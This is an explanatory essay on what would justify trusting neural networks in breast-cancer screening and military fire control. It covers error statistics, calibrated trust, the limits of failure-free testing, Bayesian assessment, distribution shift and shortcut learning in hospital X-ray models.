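# Justifying Trust in Neural Networks for Medical Diagnosis and Weapons Fire Control

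## What the two kinds of system do, and what trusting them means

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, finds the rule for telling a tumour from healthy tissue and stores it as a long list of numbers. Hospitals use neural networks to look for disease in scans, and armed forces use them to recognise objects that a weapon might be about to hit. This recognition is part of fire control, which comprises the sensing, tracking, classification, aiming and firing functions that direct a weapon at a target. In both uses a wrong answer can kill, and the doctor or the weapon's operator has little chance of checking in time how the network reached it. Engineers have been asking since the 1990s what would justify relying on neural networks under these conditions.

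### One mammogram

Germany's breast screening programme has two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added Transpara, a commercial network from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, as a third reader at six sites. The case of a 69-year-old woman, one of 15,356 in the study, shows how the radiologists and the network work together.

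The X-ray machine takes four pictures, two of each breast. The network searches them for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lumps, and gives every suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. A look-up table that the manufacturer keeps secret then converts the highest region score into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*). In the version that Lehnen and colleagues used, any region scoring 60 or above gives the examination a score of 10.

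The network marked one region in this woman's left breast as a mass and scored it 64. This gave her examination an overall score of 10, and the study's rule sent every examination with that score to a consensus meeting. Both radiologists had read her images without seeing the score, and neither had flagged them. At the meeting, two readers and a programme director reviewed the images with the score available and saw an architectural distortion (breast tissue pulled out of its normal shape). They ordered more imaging, and laboratory analysis of the tissue confirmed an invasive cancer.

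The network contributed one marked region and one score, which was four points above the manufacturer's threshold. To test how much such scores vary, Alström's group X-rayed an artificial breast containing a lump five times at each machine setting, changing nothing between exposures. At ordinary clinical settings, a newer version of Transpara gave the same lump scores from 33 to 56. Radiologists at the hospital considered the lump highly suspicious and would have called a real patient back. The 23-point spread is much larger than the four-point margin, but it comes from one model lump and a handful of exposures, so the spread in real patients may well be different.

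The German study also includes the opposite case, a 65-year-old woman with triple-negative breast cancer. Cancers of this type lack the three receptors that many breast cancer drugs act on, and they tend to be aggressive. The network gave her examination a 2, but one of the two radiologists detected the cancer.

### Where the score comes from

Developers start from a general-purpose formula with a very large number of adjustable quantities, called weights. At first the weights are random and the output is nonsense. The developers then feed in training data, meaning examples with known answers; for the German version of Transpara these were more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them with cancers that a biopsy had proved. The program compares its output with the right answer for each example and adds up the discrepancies. If *f(x; w)* is the output for image *x* under weights *w*, and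 *y* is the right answer (1 for cancer, 0 for none), a common textbook choice for the total error is

*E(w) = Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²*

where the sum runs over all the training examples. The procedure nudges each weight in whichever direction makes *E* smaller, then does it again, many thousands of times. When the developers are satisfied they freeze the weights, and those weights are the rule.

This is why reading the code helps so little. Nabney, Paven and colleagues pointed out in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* that the weights are the only part of the model specific to the job. The same software with other weights could predict the behaviour of a marine engine. An inspector who reads the code line by line will learn how training works, but nothing about how the model identifies tumours.

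A network can also drive *E* almost to zero by fitting chance features of its training examples, and then perform badly on other patients. Developers therefore measure performance on test data, which are examples held back from training. This gives a fair estimate of performance only for patients who resemble those in the test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, such as images from another make of X-ray machine or patients from another population. Nabney's group explained that the data constrain what a network does where training examples are plentiful, but where there are few or none, very little constrains it and its output is unreliable.

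### Counting the errors

Lehnen and colleagues report enough data to fill in the basic table for a threshold of 10, meaning the network flags a case when its examination score is above that.

| | Breast cancer found | No breast cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flagged | 102 | 1,121 | 1,223 |
| Network did not flag | 13 | 14,120 | 14,133 |
| Total | 115 | 15,241 | 15,356 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 102 of 115, or 88.7%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 14,120 of 15,241, or 92.6%. Both sound high, and yet only about one flag in twelve was a cancer, because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. (A radar that watches a busy civil air route has the same problem with hostile aircraft.)

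The figure of 115 calls for some caution because it covers only the cancers that somebody found. A woman whom both radiologists and the network had passed went home until her next appointment, so any cancer they had missed was not counted. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, ran Transpara over 257,671 stored Danish mammograms and also counted cancers that surfaced before the next screening, within two years. By that count, its sensitivity was 63.7%. Their threshold was stricter than the one in the German study, which explains some of the drop, but the radiologists' sensitivity was lower too. Two radiologists together found 91.3% of the counted cancers in the German study and 73.9% in the Danish one. A sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows how long the researchers kept looking for missed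 cancers.

The threshold matters just as much, and somebody has to choose it. ScreenPoint does not intend Transpara to read mammograms on its own and provides no built-in threshold for that use, so Elhakim and colleagues tried two. At 9.57 on the ten-point scale, the network had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 96.5%. At 9.71, the figures were 58.6% and 97.8%. With the same weights and images, the lower threshold found 104 more cancers and, based on the study's rates, flagged about 3,400 more examinations of women without cancer. Which threshold is better can't be decided by statistics. The group also warned that thresholds fitted to their sample, which came entirely from one make of X-ray machine, might not suit another clinic.

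Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The German study's AUC was 0.94. The AUC is a useful measure of how well a network ranks people, but a clinic works at one threshold, where two networks with the same AUC can miss quite different numbers of cancers.

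### One radar track

A weapons fire-control system may have to defend ships against a missile. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that has long worked on naval air defence, describes a missile launched at a group of ships from 100 nautical miles away. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in about three minutes.

Radar first detects an object. In Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, software then merges the reports of several sensors into one track file, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. A track is a running record of one object's position, course and speed. The next step is to identify what the object is, such as a missile, a fighter or an airliner, and whose it is. Its speed, height, course and reply to a coded radio challenge all help to identify it. The crew and the software then assess the threat and choose a weapon.

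The aiming solution is geometry. If the target is at position *p* relative to the ship and moves with velocity *v*, and the interceptor averages speed *s*, the computer looks for the time *t* at which

*|p + vt| = st*

and sends the interceptor to that point. A missile 60 km out that flies straight at the ship at 1 km per second will meet an interceptor of equal speed after 30 seconds, 30 km away. (Real systems keep correcting for manoeuvres, drag and measurement error.) Nothing in this step has to come from examples.

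The last step is permission to fire. In NAVSEA's account, operators select the weapon. But because there are only three minutes to respond, navies also let crews decide in advance how much the system should do by itself, usually through hand-written rules. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* refers to "doctrine" that people enter manually to adjust and select the combat system's automatic reactions. Such a rule might treat a track as hostile if it is inbound, above a certain speed, below a certain height and silent when challenged. An officer can read that rule, object to the height limit, and change it.

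A neural network is most naturally used for classification, where the input is a picture or a radar signature and no one can write a satisfactory rule for what a tank looks like from above. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that a growing number of drones, loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target), air defences and ground vehicles use onboard computer vision for jobs such as navigation and target identification. Like Transpara, the classifier turns an image into a score, which is then converted into a label using a threshold. Tracking and aiming can still use conventional mathematics, and permission to fire can still come from a person or a written rule.

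A weapon can select targets autonomously without using machine learning. This is true of air defence systems, robotic sentry guns and guided munitions, all of which SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) covers. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* notes that the older systems were mostly defensive, stood in a fixed place beside their operator, and used fixed target profiles. Their record shows how well written rules have worked, so it applies only partly to a learned classifier.

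The consequences of a wrong label also differ. SIPRI (2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, in which a false identification can lead straight to lethal action, from decision-support systems, in which the error has to pass through a person first. An interceptor that fires by itself is in the first group, and nobody reviews its identification before it fires. The network in the German mammography study is in the second. It raised 1,223 flags, and after consensus meetings the doctors called back 424 women.

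### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the system's fitness for a stated task under stated conditions. People often confuse the two, as when a developer promises to "increase trust" in a product without having improved it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard treatment, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour, because an operator may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for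 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as in the paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers.

They also wanted trust to be specific, varying with the function and the moment. In the German figures, Transpara flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers, a type that is hard to see, while the average radiologist caught 7. Of the 12 triple-negative cancers, it flagged 8 and the average radiologist caught 10. These numbers are very small, and the second difference could easily be chance. Still, a radiologist who trusted the product equally in all cases would struggle to use it well.

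Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trusting a model always means trusting it to keep some contract. They call a model trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, so a network can be trustworthy for one contract but not for another. For a screening network, the contract might be a minimum sensitivity at a set specificity, among women of screening age, on a named X-ray machine. For a target classifier, the contract might be a limit on how often the classifier labels an airliner as a missile.

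Their second idea is a causal test. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's trustworthiness, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Suppose a doctor trusts a program because its screens look expensive. If its predictions got worse but the screens stayed the same, the doctor would still trust it, so the trust is unwarranted even while the program works well. Jacovi and Miller turn this into an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust, secretly degrade or improve the model, and measure trust again.

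Whether trust is warranted in this sense depends on what caused it, which a hospital or a navy can rarely observe. It can, however, compare how much it relies on a system with the evidence that the system is trustworthy. Trust is justified when the reliance matches the trustworthiness the evidence supports, so a lucky guess about a good system doesn't count. The evidence must also meet conditions, which for test data Jacovi and Miller list as accurate labels, a representative sample, little drift since collection, and a measure that corresponds to the contract. The count of 115 cancers above fits the last condition poorly if the contract covers all cancers and the count includes only those somebody found.

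Errors in either direction kill people. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, killing the aircrew. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, uses the Patriot cases and the shooting down of three airliners to identify problems in human-machine interaction. Patriot classified its tracks by written rules, so the deaths are not evidence against neural networks. They do show that accepting a machine's label without enough checking (automation bias) can kill people when the label is used to decide whether to fire a weapon.

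Undertrust is harder to see, because harm that follows an ignored warning looks like any other harm. The best data come from a Swedish screening trial in which two radiologists and a network each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports how often women were called back after a consensus meeting when only one of the three readers had flagged the examination. When that reader was a radiologist, 14.2% of the women were called back, and 3.4% of those had cancer. When it was the network, 4.6% were called back, and 22% of those had cancer.

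The 22% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a meeting that follows up only the most alarming cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. A fairer comparison is between the number of cancers found and the total number of flags, including those not followed up. The 1,886 cases flagged only by the network led doctors to find 19 cancers, and the 1,858 flagged only by radiologists led them to find 9, although they followed up the network's flags a third as often. This suggests that the doctors gave the network's flags too little weight. When AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* covered the results, the investigators did not yet know whether there were more cancers among the 1,800 network flags that the doctors had dismissed. They had to wait to see which of the women fell ill.

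### The question in the 1990s

Lloyd's Register, which has sold safety certification since 1760, mostly to shipping, anticipated the problem and paid researchers at Aston University in Birmingham to work on it. Fischer (1997) openly describes the motives in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis from that project. Networks were about to enter safety-related products, the usual methods of software assessment no longer covered everything, and the first assessor to offer a method would have a market. Lloyd's Register could also be liable if a certified system failed under the conditions on its certificate. Fischer put most of the effort into how noisy the data are and how well they represent the task, because a network's behaviour comes from its data.

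Nabney and colleagues tried the project's guidelines on two real applications. One was an engine controller at an early stage. The other, already in use as an aid to clinicians, classified brain-wave recordings from sleeping patients. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, on 7,200 samples and under clinical conditions. The assessors still found that it tended to label unfamiliar data as "wakefulness", that the working system had no check for unfamiliar data, and that nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect it. This is the problem of distribution shift, found in the 1990s in a network that was tiny by present standards. Nabney and colleagues were still hopeful. They thought that formal proof was generally impractical, but that careful development and proper testing should make it possible to check a network about as effectively as ordinary software.

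Kurd and Kelly, of the University of York, disagreed a few years later in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. They found many methods for improving networks' performance but no convincing argument that any network was safe, which was why networks in safety-critical roles were typically restricted to giving advice. They argued that an acceptable safety case would need analysis of the network's internal workings as well as good test results. They set out four criteria for such a case: the network computes the intended function, or a known part of it; its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable as it learns; it tolerates faulty inputs; and it produces no hazardous outputs. They conceded that meeting these criteria might reduce performance, for example if a network were allowed to learn during development but not once in service.

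Officially, the diagnostic systems are still restricted to giving advice. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared Transpara 2.1.0 in November 2024. Under the clearance summary, doctors should not base decisions about a patient solely on the program's analysis (FDA, 2024; reproduced in Innolitics, 2024). Practice has changed somewhat, though. Alström and colleagues report that Stockholm and Copenhagen, which used to have two radiologists read each mammogram, now use one radiologist with access to a network.

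## What failure-free testing can prove

A developer who wants to show that a system is safe can run it many times and report that it never failed. How much this proves depends mainly on the number of runs. The same simple arithmetic applies to a network that must not miss a cancer and to a target classifier that must not label an airliner as a missile.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on the next. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, so the tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

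*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore

*p ≈ 3/n*

If no failures occur in *n* trials, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster with a procedure, provided that *n* is above 30. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above 1% at that confidence level, but cannot rule out lower rates. For small numbers the exact equation is better, and it shows that 20 missile firings without a miss are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

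Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact equation). What counts as a trial depends on the claim. If the claim is about missed cancers, only women with cancer count. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, a clinic would have to screen 500,000 women to find 3,000 with cancer. The German mammography study had only 115 women with cancer. If the claim is about airliners labelled as missiles, every airliner is a trial, and a radar crew can collect those quickly.

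Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free run would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. This does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be that safe. The bound is a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate, not a best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds.

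Systems that are better than the target often fail this test. A system that fails once in 2,000 trials has half the target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass therefore needs a system that fails much less often than the target allows.

If one failure does occur, the tester has to count the ways of seeing either none or one:

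*(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05*

With one failure in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*. A claim of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000, and a second failure raises that to about 6,300. If the tester stops at 3,000 with one failure, the bound is only 1 in 630. These figures assume that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Someone who plans for 3,000, sees a failure and then continues to 4,740 has two chances to pass, and a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

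### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators of civil aircraft ask for less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, proving that a system meets the limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of running a single copy.

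NASA engineers ran into the same problem with a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but the equipment was so expensive that Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

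One way around this is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but common faults appear early and rare ones take ever longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. For one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken 340,000 years.

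Networks are even harder to repair. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that nobody can adjust a network's parameters to remove a particular error, because nobody knows where in the calculation the error arose. Developers can add the image that caused it to the training data and retrain, but this may change all the weights, in which case the earlier tests were of a different model.

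Another idea is to have three teams each write a version of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard for everybody. Two networks trained on the same scans would probably share hard cases too.

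Fast testing of slow systems is more promising. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in service, and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years. They set this aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs per second. A mammography network is much closer to the slow case, and researchers have already run one over 257,671 stored Danish examinations. The limit on such tests is the number of women whose true condition is known, not computing time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the doubt is now whether the test equipment is sound and whether it recognises a failure when one happens. Simulated missiles raise the same doubt, since a classifier might do well on them and badly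 on real ones.

Neither paper proves that testing is useless for ordinary targets. Readers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 the two denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

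Many medical uses do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. In the 1993 paper's example, a surgical robot could reduce risk even if it were only moderately dependable, because human surgeons fail fairly often. The same applies to a network that works alongside radiologists who miss a tenth or a quarter of cancers. The paper also says that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a crew needs sophisticated equipment for protection from the enemy, and that sophistication conflicts with the simple design that would make the equipment safer for the crew.

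Some fire-control errors must be very rare, though, because there are so many opportunities for them. If a radar site tracks 1,000 civil aircraft a day and should label fewer than one of them hostile in ten years, its error rate must be below 1 in 3.65 million. Under the rule of three, showing this takes about 11 million tracks without an error, or 30 years of observation at that site. Thirty sites could collect that many tracks in a year without firing anything, if they all ran the same software and saw similar traffic.

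### Starting from earlier evidence

The rule of three ignores what the assessor knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can defend a complete distribution, and after a test with no failures the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations.

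Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to avoid inventing the missing details. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90% confident that this system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion, and the assessor reports that conclusion. Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal *ε*. If the system then passes *n* trials without a failure, Zhao and colleagues prove that the assessor can have at least this much confidence that the rate is below *p*:

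*C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]*

The worst prior puts all the hope on a system that only just meets the goal, and all the doubt on one that only just misses the claim and so is the hardest bad system to expose. For a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a claim of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives these numbers of trials:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence in the claim |
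|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 3,000 failure-free tests, so the prior reduces the number of tests only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident in the stricter goal. The saving comes from this initial confidence. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure of the stricter goal needs no tests to support the looser claim.

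Zhao and colleagues did this calculation for driverless cars. To show that the cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers did in 2013, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. The billion-hour claim would still take about 86,000 years of failure-free testing, even with 90% prior confidence in a goal a hundred times stricter than the claim. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal itself unless the assessor has further evidence.

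Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the 90% from a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can check by established methods and which intervenes when the learned part goes wrong. A developer might instead point to a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all of *n* earlier products succeeded, and the assessor knew nothing else, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. But a success means a product known to fail no more than once in 10,000 trials, and establishing that takes about 30,000 failure-free trials per product. This approach makes sense only if the products built up those records in ordinary service.

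A single failure also greatly increases the testing required under a strong prior. If the claim for the cars is 4.12 deaths per billion miles and the assessor has the same 90% confidence as before, the formula requires about 186 million miles with no deaths. With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it requires 3.9 billion miles, roughly 21 times as many, whereas one failure raises the classical requirement by only about 60%. The increase is so large because the assessor's confidence was compatible with a nearly perfect car, and a death is so improbable in such a car that it is strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

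The problem can be worse for classifiers because they make two kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider an assessor who cannot rule out that a good version of the classifier would practically never make one of those errors, such as a false alarm. A single false alarm then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of correct answers restores it. If the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each kind of error, confidence recovers, but slowly. After 900 billion correct classifications and one error, recovery takes another 10 trillion correct classifications. An assessor whose log recorded the failure but not its kind would have calculated about a thousandth of that number and mistaken it for a conservative estimate.

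*The Role of Informative Priors* argues against this much caution, saying it is "better to be candid than conservative" because a deliberately pessimistic figure can backfire in later calculations. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, showing that the worst prior for one question can give an over-optimistic answer to another. The method is probably most useful for checking someone else's claim, because it shows how much of the final confidence was there before testing began.

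### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if the thing being looked for is rare. *The First Positive* describes a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. The test had given no false positives in 13,000 healthy people. If its false-positive rate really is zero, every positive result is right. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are right, and at 3 in 13,000, the highest rate the rule of three allows, only 1.7% are. So even with a perfect record on 13,000 people, a patient who tests positive can't know from that record whether the result is probably right or probably wrong.

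The two examples below are illustrations with invented round numbers.

| | Breast screening | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 100,000 women | 10,000 tracks |
| True cases | 600 cancers | 10 hostile objects |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 99% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99% |
| True alarms | 480 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 1,988 | 99.9 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 19% | 9% |

In the screening example, the network finds 480 of the 600 cancers. It also flags 2% of the 99,400 women without cancer, which is 1,988 women, so about 19% of its alarms are true. Most programmes can accept this rate because the next step after an alarm is a meeting or another scan.

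The air-defence classifier is more accurate on both measures but gives a worse result. It catches nearly all of the ten hostile objects, but it also labels 1% of the other 9,990 as hostile, so about 91% of its "hostile" labels are wrong. A crew that fired on the label alone would mostly be firing at friends and civilians. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make about half the labels right. For 99% of them to be right, the specificity would have to be 99.999%. By the rule of three, showing that would require testing the classifier on about 300,000 harmless tracks without a single error.

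These shares depend on the situation as much as on the classifier. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, as might happen in a mass attack, only 8% of the same classifier's "hostile" labels would be wrong. A crew that learned to trust the label during the attack would trust it far too much once hostile tracks became rare again.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match the conditions of use, and the model stays the same.

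Tests can easily fail to be independent. Three thousand video frames of one tank on one afternoon count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a classifier that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who suspects that successes may come in runs. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rises, peaks and then falls, because a very long perfect run starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. The fall does not happen if the software may contain no faults at all. Engineers can sometimes argue for that possibility in a simple reactor shutdown system, but hardly in a neural network.

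An adapting enemy breaks independence in a different way, by choosing the inputs. A random test estimates only how often a classifier fails on inputs that turn up by chance. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes deliberate alterations, often too slight for a person to see, that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. If a classifier fails on one input in 10,000 and the enemy finds that input, the enemy will use it repeatedly. One failure then makes the next more likely, and the failure rate measured in the test no longer predicts how often the classifier will fail in use. Hospitals largely avoid this problem because diseases do not adapt to the classifier.

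When a system moves to new surroundings, its test conditions may no longer match its conditions of use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, says that models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. Accuracy often drops under this kind of distribution shift. Evidence from the old surroundings is still useful, but less than one might hope. In the driverless-car example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has completed its 69 million miles in one city and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no more testing is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs another 19 million failure-free miles there. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the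 first city, because the assessor's strong prior applied only to the first city.

The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city, so retraining breaks the last assumption. Salako and Muhammad say their results hold only between significant updates, and they count further training or a changed decision threshold as an update. Yet according to the National Academies study, deploying such models safely and effectively requires continually retraining them as conditions change. An air force that follows this advice replaces its tested model with an untested one. If it retrains every month and a full test takes a year, no version will be in service long enough to finish its test, and confidence in each new model has to come largely from an argument that it is no worse than the last.

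## Accuracy on stored data, and why it falls elsewhere

Most evidence about diagnostic networks comes from stored cases, such as archived hospital scans whose outcomes doctors already know. The results are often excellent, but the same network often does worse at another hospital.

### How a retrospective test works

A retrospective test runs a finished model on cases that doctors have already dealt with. Developers divide the archive into data for training, data for choices such as when to stop training, and held-out data for the test. Each held-out case has a reference label, the answer that the test counts as correct. Developers should fix the decision threshold before they see the held-out results, because otherwise they could choose one that happens to suit those cases. Then they run the model on the held-out cases and count the errors.

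A test is internal if the held-out cases come from the same hospitals as the training cases. External validation tests the finished model on data from places or times not used to build it.

Even a test that looks careful can leak, giving the model information about the answers that it would not have in use. One public collection of chest X-rays, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, or nearly four each on average. If developers split the images into training and test sets without grouping them by patient, most test patients would also appear in the training data, and the network could score well by recognising patients from features such as their ribs. Splitting the collection by patient prevents this. Leaks are harder to rule out with general-purpose language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of published text, which may include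 the case reports used to test them, along with the diagnoses.

The labels can be wrong too, since many are only what a doctor wrote at the time. The cases may also not resemble the ones doctors see in a clinic, for example if they come from journals, which tend to print clear pictures.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on images from different hospitals. They used 158,323 images from the NIH's hospital, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both, but none on Indiana images. The table gives the networks' AUCs on patients whose images were not used in training.

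| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. More strangely, the third network (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled patients but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two groups that made up the pool.

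The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). As a result, about 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and the program ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both are from the same hospital, in which case the program ranks them correctly half the time. Its AUC is then about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images and got 0.861.

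A network can easily learn such a rule. When the group trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough alone to identify it as an NIH image. The hospital's identity is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition of interest.

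To check that the networks used this shortcut, the group built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who looked only at the internal test would therefore have preferred the network that did worse in Indiana.

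The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana came with a large rise in false alarms. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the third network wrongly flagged 29% of pneumonia-free images in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues set that threshold separately for each test, using the correct labels. A new clinic has no such labels, and would have to reuse the old threshold without knowing what share of pneumonia cases it caught.

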